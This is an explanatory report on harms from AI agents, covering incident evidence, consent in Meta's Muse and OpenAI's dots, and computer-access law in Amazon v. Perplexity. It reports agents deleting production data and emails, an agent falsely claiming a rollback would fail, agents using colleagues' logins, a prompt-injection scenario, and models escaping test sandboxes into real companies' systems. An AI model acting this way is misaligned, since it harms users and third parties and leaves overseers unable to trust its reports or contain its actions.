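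We can't calculate how often agents cause harm from the number of public cases alone. That number is N × h × r, where N is the number of tasks agents carry out, h is the fraction of tasks that cause harm and r is the fraction of those harms that become public. For example, there would be 100 public cases if agents carried out a billion tasks, one in 10 million caused harm and every harm was reported. There would also be 100 if they carried out 10 million tasks, one in 1,000 caused harm and one harm in a hundred was reported.

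The incidents that become public are probably a small and highly unrepresentative share of the total. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all told their stories on social media, where a dramatic loss attracts attention. An accountant who lost a folder would more likely call her IT support, and might never tell her clients.

Databases that collect these stories repeat their gaps and add some errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that Yue's agent "attempted" to delete her emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says that it deleted hundreds. *Incident 1542* relies on one Business Insider article and was created almost four months after the event. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and says that the agent ignored her commands, but it omits her explanation that the agent had lost her main instruction.

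Early accounts of an incident also tend to persist. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database mentions the recovery in its summary, but a report filed under the same incident, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), still calls the destruction irretrievable. Windows Central's article on Yue says Replit's agent deleted a company's code base, but the agent actually deleted a database. Anyone who counts incidents or adds up losses from such entries should first check what happened afterwards.

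Studies of complete sessions avoid part of the problem because they include sessions where nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for points where the programmer objected to the agent's actions. Objections became rarer overall, but a growing share of them concerned broken rules and inaccurate progress reports. Because the total shrank, the larger share may not mean that agents broke more rules. The method also misses any damage the programmer did not notice.

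Developers have the best records of such incidents but publish little from them. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about models that got into outside companies' systems during tests. It complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this answer as the agent "on the record, in writing".

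A model produces such an explanation like any other text, from its training and the conversation so far. By then the conversation included a question that implied the agent had done wrong, and the agent could read the rules it was supposed to follow. It could have written a convincing apology from the question and the rules alone, without access to whatever had led it to choose the command. Live Science adds that models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to write what will satisfy the user. The explanation may still be right, since a mistaken guess about staging fits the other facts, but the agent might have written much the same thing if the cause had been different.

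Such statements can badly mislead users. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, which nobody can check, and that a rollback would not work, which Lemkin found to be false. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Yue's agent wrote an apology, adding that it had saved her instruction as a permanent rule and that it would not happen again. A saved rule is harder to lose than a sentence in a conversation, but the agent still had permission to delete mail.

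Records made at the time are better evidence. Investigators could check Railway's log for the token the agent used and the request it made, and check the summary left by compaction to see whether Yue's instruction was still there. Reasoning a model wrote before it acted, like DeepSeek's remark about switching accounts, is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, though it may also be incomplete. Investigators can also rerun the task many times, changing one thing at a time, as Wang and colleagues did. If the accountant finds a folder missing, she should stop the agent and copy its logs before asking it anything, because a long conversation about the loss could trigger another compaction and remove the text that would explain it.

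## What the user has consented to

The logs may also record that the accountant clicked "Allow" weeks before the folder disappeared. The click proves that she granted a permission, but the agent is authorized to do only what she understood she was agreeing to.

Consent that can justify an agent's actions must meet four conditions. The user must know what she is granting. She must grant it for a specific purpose, so that access given for one job doesn't extend to another, just as a patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to a second one while under anaesthetic. She must be able to refuse without losing something she can't reasonably do without. And she must be able to withdraw her consent. European data-protection law sets similar conditions, but they make sense outside the law too.

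Developers ask for consent through a broad grant at installation, a standing rule for one type of action, or an approval prompt before a single action. Meta's Muse has had problems with the first two.

### Muse and the message from a sister

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, describes more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees reported unwanted actions by Muse. Muse reminded one employee, who used it on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote. She said she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague who had similar surprises found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

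Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots together with the accessibility settings that Apple provides for people with disabilities. Both times it bypassed Meta's "Connector" tool and relied on permissions from the initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

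Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. According to Meta's comments in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), Android users must opt in to notification access, which is not specific to Muse, and Mac users must click to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta also said its employees have different versions of Muse from the public's.

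The employee's "by default" and Meta's "opt in" seem to contradict each other. They may describe different versions, or the same setup step, which a user can easily accept without thinking. Either way, Meta answers only part of the complaint. Many people won't realise that permission to read notifications can include the text of an encrypted message, because the permission is named after the mechanism. Having to confirm twice on a Mac gives the user more time to think, but no more information about which apps Muse will read.

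The Connector tool makes this worse. Meta tells users they have full control over which apps they connect, so someone who leaves Signal unconnected has, as far as she can tell, refused access to it. Her refusal should apply however the agent reaches the app, and Meta could build Muse that way. Until it does, a user who wants to withdraw consent has to find the permissions in her phone's or computer's settings, because disconnecting an app in Muse would presumably leave the agent's other routes to it open. Apple changed its operating system in the week of the Reuters story to give people more control over agents' use of data. An Inc. columnist had accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac.

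Other posts described messages that seemed meant for somebody else. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were another person's. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made them up, but Ma later said the stray messages had been confirmed as hallucinations, text the model had invented. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team had blamed built-in prompts that push Muse to engage users between sessions.

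So these messages are not evidence that Muse leaked anyone's data. They still matter for consent, because a user who can't tell an invented balance from a real one can't know whether the agent has exceeded her permission. People who install an agent to run errands also may not have asked it to start conversations.

### The keyboard in Toronto

In late September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and asked Muse to handle the inquiries. He gave it his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages so that it could reply without prompting him each time. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which is based on The Guardian's reporting, Muse arranged for a buyer to come to the building and suggested in its reply that Robb was home. Robb was out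 and didn't know about the arrangement. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. After going through the activity with Meta, he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. Meta's own review turned up "no breach of privacy controls", according to David Singleton, one of the executives at its Superintelligence Labs.

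Singleton and Robb can both be right, since Singleton was describing the permission and Robb was describing the authority he meant to give. When the story first came out, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, sensibly left open whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or followed them. Meta's review suggests that it followed them, which makes the case more useful as a test of standing rules. A rule can allow something the user never pictured even when the software works correctly.

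"Allow Always" specifies how long the permission lasts but gives little indication of what it covers. Answering whether the keyboard is still for sale and inviting a stranger to the building both count as Marketplace messages, though most sellers would consider them very different decisions. A friend handling the sale would probably have checked that Robb was in before sending anyone round. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer. That would help with his first condition, knowledge, but separate permissions for replies and visits would help more, because he could then allow one and not the other.

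Sood reports that Robb afterwards told Muse not to agree to pickups without checking with him. That is an instruction to the model, like the one that disappeared from Summer Yue's inbox session, and "Allow Always" would still permit the messages. Switching off the standing permission would be safer, but then every "Is this still available?" would need his approval. Closing the app doesn't withdraw consent either, since Muse keeps working.

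### Approval prompts that nobody reads

A prompt asking Robb whether to invite this buyer to his building would have prevented the episode. Prompts for single actions inform the user and tie consent to a purpose better than the other usual practices, but only if the user reads them.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times each working day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every four weeks, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. By then she has learned to approve by habit, because approving is almost always right. This habit is usually called approval fatigue, and it is a fairly rational response to the prompts she has seen.

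People paid little attention to permissions even before AI agents. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions shown when they installed an app. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android has since moved many of these requests from installation to when an app first needs the access.

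Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure does not show how many they approved without reading, since a careful user would also approve most requests from an agent that usually behaves well. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because an attentive person should have refused nearly all of them and the human testers did not.

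Developers have responded by asking less often and having software check more, as Anthropic does in auto mode. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an "Auto approve" setting, under which ChatGPT reviews each new web address and pauses only if the site seems unsafe. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. In Muse, the Sentinel approves what Muse sends out.

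An automated check can be better than a tired person at detecting danger, but it can't consent on the user's behalf. By Meta's description, the Sentinel must have approved the message that gave out Robb's address. Nothing in the message was malicious, and Robb had supplied the address to sell the keyboard. But the Sentinel couldn't determine whether he wanted a visitor that day without having someone ask him.

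This suggests prompting users only for decisions that depend on what they want and letting software handle the rest. OpenAI's cloud browser works roughly this way. It is designed to request confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a booking or a payment. People are more likely to read such requests if they are rare.

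The agent must also recognise when a decision needs the user's permission. Meta describes separate checks for some steps, including purchases, yet *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports an employee's complaint that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The public version may behave differently from the employee's, or the employee may have forgotten a standing rule like Robb's, but neither explanation would help a user left with such a booking.

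### Signing in once with Dots

Since 2 December 2026, OpenAI's dots can sign in to supported websites with passwords the user has saved. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on a phone. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI says the model does not see the password.

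This consent is better informed than consent in the Muse setup because the user decides at the time the dot needs the account, when she can see the site's name and usually has a particular task in mind. If she instead types a password into the cloud browser's sign-in form, a second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to trick people into giving their passwords to a fake site.

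But the dot stays signed in after the task ends, until the login expires. How long that takes depends largely on the website. A bank may end a session after minutes, while a shop may keep one open for months. The user has therefore approved access for a period that she did not choose and may not know. Notebookcheck also objects that the cookie that keeps the session open is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, and that it sits on a computer the user can't see.

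OpenAI limits what the dot may do during that time. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and the dot is designed to ask before making a payment or a booking. These limits cover actions with consequences in the world, but the dot may need no further approval to read pages on a site the user has already allowed. If the accountant signed a dot in to the tax authority's website to check one client's refund, it might be able to open the other 29 clients' records until the session ended.

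She could end the session by clearing the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings. However, Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users currently cannot view, delete or directly modify individual dot memories. Switching off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories but does not delete those the dot already has. Xcelcor also found no help page explaining how to remove a login saved in ChatGPT's password manager when it looked a day after the feature came out. A user can therefore withdraw consent to further access within a minute but can only partly undo the effects of having given it.

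### People who never agreed

The sister who wrote on Signal had no part in setting up Muse. The employee could have consented only for herself, even if she had understood every permission. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, where Meta's users could fill Muse's memory with details about friends, family and contacts, who have no way to opt out.

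Senders have never fully controlled who reads their messages. A manager's secretary opens the post, and a husband reads his wife's texts aloud while she drives. Few people would say either needs the sender's consent. If an agent did no more than these helpers do, requiring prior consent from everyone who writes to its user would be excessive and would make email agents impossible.

A secretary who reads her employer's letters does not normally copy every one to an outside company, and she works for one office. A cloud agent that reads a user's mail processes the text on its provider's computers and may keep it for months. If millions of people use the same provider, its agents may hold many separate records about a person who has never used one. The provider does not necessarily combine these records, but the person has no practical way to find out or object.

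An accountant's clients send her their passports so that she can do their tax returns, and they expect her to keep them confidential. She can't meet that expectation just by consenting to an agent's access on their behalf. She could tell them which agent she uses and what it can open, and keep it out of the folders of anyone who objects. Keeping it out of those clients' email as well would take more work, such as setting up a separate mailbox. She can't realistically ask the clients' employees, whose payslips are in the same folders, so she would protect them better by giving the agent access to payslips only when a task requires it. Data-protection law imposes further duties on her whether or not anyone consents.

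The Toronto buyer was also a third party. He may have cared less about privacy than about knowing that he was arranging the visit with software that had no information about whether anyone was home. If the message had said so, he could have asked Robb himself to confirm before travelling.

### Signal's objection

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. The phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an agent on the phone can then read it too. The encryption still works as designed, but it no longer keeps the messages private to the people in the conversation.

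In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), objects to Siri AI and Gemini, the agents that Apple and Google are building into their operating systems. She calls this "an existential threat to Signal". She objects partly to the power this gives the two companies, since every app has to run on somebody's operating system and Signal can't avoid an agent that is part of it. Messages the agent captures then pass into local databases or remote servers beyond Signal's control. According to a statement quoted in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* (Smalley, 2026), this "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation".

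Signal now blocks screenshots on iOS 27 by default, and does so on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can switch this off, but the company warns that doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026). Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because an agent may still find content through the device's file system. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), by the anoni.net community, adds that the Mac app lacks this protection.

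The block would probably not have stopped Muse in the Reuters tests, because Muse read notifications rather than the screen on Android, and there was no block on the Mac. To prevent this on Android, a user can set Signal to leave message text out of notifications, but she can't make her contacts do the same.

A friend who copies a message knows that he is doing it and can hesitate, whereas an agent may capture a whole conversation without either person noticing. This partly answers the objection that Signal never controlled what recipients did, since anyone could photograph a screen or repeat a secret. Whittaker's argument is strongest against capture that happens by default, and weaker when a recipient deliberately asks an agent to read out a message, which is much closer to asking a person for help. Signal currently allows for this difference by keeping its block on unless the user turns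 it off, though the user's contacts have no say in that decision.

### When an employer installs the agent

An employee's "yes" to an employer is weak evidence of consent, because she may lose a promotion or her job if she refuses. For this reason, European data-protection regulators have long doubted whether employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data. Dots are available by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so staff may have an agent they did not ask for, although somebody in the company can still decide whether to keep it.

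An employer is entitled to decide how staff do much of their work. If the accountant hired an assistant, she could require him to file documents with an agent, just as she could require particular accounting software, because she owns the business and answers to its clients. But his mailbox might also contain a note about his illness or a complaint about her, and an agent with one shared connection could make these visible to colleagues. It is not obvious that he consented to this by taking the job.

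Employers would be more honest if they did not rely on employees' consent. They can explain why the work needs the agent, limit it to the relevant folders, and give staff somewhere private to write. They should also avoid putting the agent on employees' personal phones, where work and private life are hardest to separate. One of the Meta employees found her sister's message in Muse on a personal phone.

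### What refusing costs, and the case for delegation

Outside work, nobody has to use an agent. People often accept inconvenient terms to get something useful, and that doesn't make their consent invalid. But users have less choice when a developer bundles access the task needs with access it doesn't, so that anyone who won't share private messages can't get help with shopping. They also have less choice if clients come to expect the speed that agents make possible. An accountant who refuses to use an agent may then have to charge more than competitors who gave agents access to client documents, including passports.

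Meta's promise that people choose which apps to connect addresses the first problem well, if it covers every way of reaching an app. The second problem is harder because no single company causes it, and its pressure may still be growing quickly. Paul reports more than 10 million downloads of Muse since September, with about a quarter of the people who set up accounts returning each day.

There is also a serious case for broad delegation. Competent adults routinely authorise others to act for them because they don't want to make every decision themselves. Someone who understands the risks and still prefers an agent that acts without checking with her is exercising her autonomy. Constant prompts would take that option away, probably without making her much safer. The argument is strongest for her own money and time. It gives her no right to hand over other people's secrets, and it assumes that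 she and the agent understand the job in roughly the same way, which Robb and Muse did not.

People whose disabilities prevent them from using a mouse or seeing a form may depend on someone else to book a train or read a letter. An agent could do this at any hour, and letting software read a medical letter may feel less intrusive than showing it to a neighbour. The agent needs broad access to the screen because its job is to operate the screen for the user. These users may also find approval prompts slow and tiring to answer, so a design that asks about everything would be worst for the people who gain most from the agent.

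That makes Muse's use of Apple's accessibility settings awkward. Those settings grant broad access because the disabled people they were designed for need it. If general-purpose agents keep using the settings to read apps that users never connected, operating-system makers will have reason to restrict them for everyone. These companies could instead offer agents a separate permission that names the apps they may read, and leave the accessibility settings for people who choose to use them as an aid. A blind user could then still let an agent read her Signal messages aloud, while someone who wanted help selling a keyboard would have no reason to give an agent access to their messages.

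## Whose access it is when an agent enters another company's system

A user can let an agent into her accounts, but the accounts are on computers that belong to a bank, a shop or a tax authority. If a shop has said it doesn't want agents, her consent may not be enough, and the agent's visit could count as unauthorised access under anti-hacking laws. A court then has to decide who entered the shop's system. It could be the user who gave the instruction, the developer whose model generated the clicks, or nobody.

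### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, lists what a company has to show in a civil claim:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
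- the defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond it;
- the defendant thereby obtained information from a "protected" computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet;
- the company lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Courts have tended to read the law narrowly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited "exceeding authorised access" to entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not exceed authorised access by opening it for a bad reason.

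An older decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), was more useful to companies that want to keep agents out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against a service that connected to people's Facebook accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Facebook could revoke the service's access even though the users had agreed to it. The developer of a shopping agent is in a similar position, because the agent also uses people's accounts with their consent but against the platform's wishes.

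### Comet in the Amazon store

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon when the user asks. The browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use its store. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a formal demand on 31 October and sued on 4 November, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that Comet put their data at risk.

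Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet. A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the program, and Comet sent the same one as Google Chrome. Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Mike Masnick replies in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out such identification every day.

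Judge Maxine Chesney found the question a close one, but on 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

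### How the Ninth Circuit decided who had entered

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", and that Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia also quotes Judge John Hinderaker, who asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 4 August both judges joined Judge Milan Smith's unanimous opinion, which rejected Tung's suggestion and vacated the injunction.

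According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court first found that the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity does not. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of pages that the browser has already fetched, and they send instructions back to the user's machine.

The court then considered whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. It held that the user "accesses" them, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not gain entry merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant cannot be the intruder either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person or company, and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person".

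The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, supported this reading. It applied in this civil case because the CFAA's words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity get into Amazon's systems. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason as its CFAA claim. The California law defines access more broadly, but the provision Amazon relied on applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

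Amazon also failed to meet the other conditions for an injunction. The court found its evidence of irreparable harm abstract, and HaystackID notes that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company alleged. Smith also wrote that barring the Assistant would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a new technology without need.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion both legally and technically. The technical description is better supported, since both sides largely agreed on how the data moved. It is much more debatable whether the person whose machine sends a request is always the person who "accesses" the other computer.

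### "Order paper towels"

Amazon asked a larger panel of 11 judges to rehear the case. In Amazon's strongest example, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, a user tells Comet only to "order paper towels". Perplexity's system could then choose Amazon, use the login stored in the browser and click through the secured pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit its store, and that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

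The August opinion had already answered a more general version of this argument, on the ground that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently because it needed the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. That shows that the user started the task but not that she decided to enter Amazon, so the example casts doubt on the statement that she accessed the store. It is weaker evidence that Perplexity accessed it, since the request would still go from her browser to Amazon. A court that cared more about who chose the destination than about which machine contacted Amazon could reasonably have decided the other way.

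Amazon also argued that the panel had refused to follow *Power Ventures* and had not deferred to the lower court's findings of fact, according to MLex (2026). The panel had considered *Power Ventures* different because the earlier court focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the service had accessed Facebook. The panel found a closer match in a 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. But that extension was passive, whereas the Assistant clicks and buys, so neither case fits well.

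Amazon objected more broadly that website owners would lose control over powerful agents entering their systems. A software trade association supported the request for a rehearing, complaining that the decision leaves "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court had said in a footnote to its August opinion that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

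### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon's claims continue.

The court decided the case on the question of access, so it did not have to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court also did not rule on whether Amazon had adequately proved a $5,000 loss. The court left unresolved the dispute over the user-agent string and possible claims under contract law or tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass).

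The facts behind the August reasoning may also change. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon, in its amended complaint, accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit and says server evidence contradicted something Perplexity had told the court. This is only an allegation so far, but if Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, the first step of that reasoning would no longer hold.

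Cloud agents such as Muse and Dots raise the same issue, but the facts are not in dispute because their requests to a shop come from the developer's machine. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use, but a cloud agent can hardly avoid them.

Cloud developers could still argue that the access is their users', by analogy with a copyright case about Cablevision's video-recording service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses the case in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But a customer who presses "record" has chosen the programme, while a user who asks an agent for paper towels may have left every choice to it.

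### The user as the remaining target

If Perplexity did not access Amazon and the Assistant cannot, the user must have done so. Masnick argues that the ruling therefore moves the legal risk from the company that makes the tool to the person who uses it. He expects frustrated platforms to send users demand letters and sue them, as the recording industry once did to its own customers. The judges wanted to protect users from criminal liability, but their ruling makes users the most obvious people to accuse.

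Accessing a computer is an offence only if the access was unauthorised. A shopper with a valid account can argue that Amazon had authorised her to enter it, and under *Van Buren* her use of an agent to open pages she may see anyway looks more like a breach of a condition of use than unauthorised access. In a civil case under the CFAA, Amazon would also have to prove a loss of at least $5,000, which a single order is unlikely to cause. A shopper could still be liable in principle, but the risk is probably small for most.

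A claim for breach of contract avoids most of these obstacles. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ Labs had not violated the CFAA by copying public data from LinkedIn. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. A company would rarely bother to sue one customer, but closing an account is much easier. If the tax authority suspended the accountant's login the week before a filing deadline because her agent had broken its rules, she could be in serious trouble without going to court.

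She might also struggle to prove what she had told the agent to do. HaystackID explains that part of the record may be on the developer's servers, and that the developer deletes it on its own schedule. A user who expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep evidence, but that duty does not extend to an outside developer. This gives her another reason to copy the agent's log early.

Developers may also be liable, even when users operate the software. Goldman describes a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands it, the brokers operated the software and RMG continued to help them, for example by passing purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster still beat RMG on several legal theories. Amazon might likewise beat Perplexity on grounds other than the CFAA.

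### When the user did not want the agent to enter

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent was doing what its users had asked. The reasoning is harder to apply when an agent enters a system its user did not want it to enter.

Suppose the accountant tells her agent to compare paper prices but stay out of her Amazon account, and it signs in anyway. Her browser made the request, so in the court's terms she might be the one who accessed Amazon, but she did not do so intentionally. If the agent works like Comet, its developer did not access Amazon, and the agent itself is not a person. Nobody would then have violated the CFAA. This result is defensible for a law against hacking, since people don't commit burglary when their dog runs into a neighbour's house, though the neighbour may still have a civil claim for the damage. If the accountant kept using the agent after learning that it repeatedly ignored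 the limit, it would be harder to believe that she did not intend the access.

In a prompt injection, the attacker does have the intent. He might plant text in an email that makes the agent open the tax authority's website and copy another client's records. Treating the agent as a tool suggests that the access is the attacker's, since he used the agent to get in. But he only supplied text that influenced an agent on someone else's machine, and never contacted the tax authority's computer himself. The Ninth Circuit held that sending instructions to the Assistant did not amount to access by Perplexity. Read literally, that reasoning would also help the attacker.

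A court could avoid this by distinguishing Comet's users, who had asked for the shopping, from the accountant, who had not asked for the theft. California's law fits better because it also covers a person who causes unauthorised access. If the attacker wanted to destroy the records, prosecutors could use another part of the CFAA, which punishes anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally damages a computer.

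The question of authorisation changes when an agent uses a password it happens to find. Lim and Neo's test agents sometimes used a colleague's login when their own failed. A login is the kind of barrier that *Van Buren* treats as marking part of a system off limits, and a user who has no right to her colleague's account can't authorise the agent to open it. The entry would be unauthorised, but she would be liable only if she intended it. Her intent would be hard to prove if she told the agent only to finish the job, but much easier if she read in the log that it had switched accounts and told it to carry on.

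In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, the agent used a token that Jer Crane had created for his own company's account at Railway. Railway received a valid request from its customer's account, so the case looks much more like a mistake made with the customer's own access rights than like hacking.

### The break-ins during tests

The public learned in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test. Masnick writes that the model used a previously unknown software flaw to leave its sandbox, then took several more steps to get into the site. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had got into three companies' systems. Some of Anthropic's instructions told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error left them a way out of the test environment. The models apparently treated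 the real systems as part of the exercise.

Developers ran these tests on their own models, and none of the agents was working on a user's computer. The tests show that a capable model can get into systems nobody meant it to enter, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where people rarely ask an agent to find security flaws.

Some people asked why prosecutors had not charged the companies under the CFAA. According to Masnick, the general view is that the companies probably did not violate it, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. OpenAI's staff had meant to keep the model inside the sandbox. Anthropic's instructions described the target as simulated, which also suggests that the company did not intend to attack a real one.

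The companies' situation differs from that of Robert Morris, who was convicted under the CFAA after he released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet. Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but he had deliberately written the program to enter other people's computers, and that was the intent the court required. The companies' staff did not choose to enter Hugging Face or the other victims' systems. Masnick adds that the break-ins did little damage compared with Morris's program.

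Setting up a sandbox carelessly, even very carelessly, is different from intending a break-in. A company that repeated the same test after July without fixing the weakness would look reckless. That could matter a great deal in a civil case, but this part of the CFAA requires more than recklessness. Prosecutors' priorities may matter too. TechCrunch, which Masnick quotes, suggests that they would have an easier case if the target had been critical infrastructure, and might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer.

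### The same facts under British law

Which machine connects to the other system matters less under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the Act's basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. That computer can be the person's own.

A developer in Perplexity's position could therefore rely less on the fact that only the user's browser contacted Amazon, because the developer's servers had performed a function when they sent the Assistant instructions on what to click. The dispute would probably be about whether the developer intended the access and whether the user's consent was enough to authorise it. Amazon's warnings would be important evidence that the developer knew Amazon objected. But the Act creates criminal offences and gives companies no right to sue, so Amazon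 would have needed a prosecution under the Act or a civil claim under another law.

The break-ins during tests would be hard to prosecute in Britain too, because a tester who believes the model is attacking a simulation neither intends to access a stranger's data nor knows the access is unauthorised.

### How companies keep agents out

Companies can try to block agents without waiting for a court. Ropes & Gray lists request limits, software that detects automated visitors, and rules requiring programs to identify themselves. A shop can also require another login check before payment. Amazon tried to block Comet by technical means before it sued, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse from its store.

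A local browser agent is hard to block because it uses the customer's own machine and login. If the shop's software is too strict, it may also block people who fill in forms quickly or use unusual browsers. A cloud agent should be easier to recognise when its requests come from the developer's data centre, but the developer could route them through other addresses, as RMG did for its ticket brokers.

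If agents identified themselves honestly, it would help websites distinguish them from people, but it would also make them easy to block. The Ninth Circuit's decision gives developers little reason to accept that disadvantage. An online shop could encourage agents to identify themselves by offering a separate interface where they can search and buy within agreed limits.

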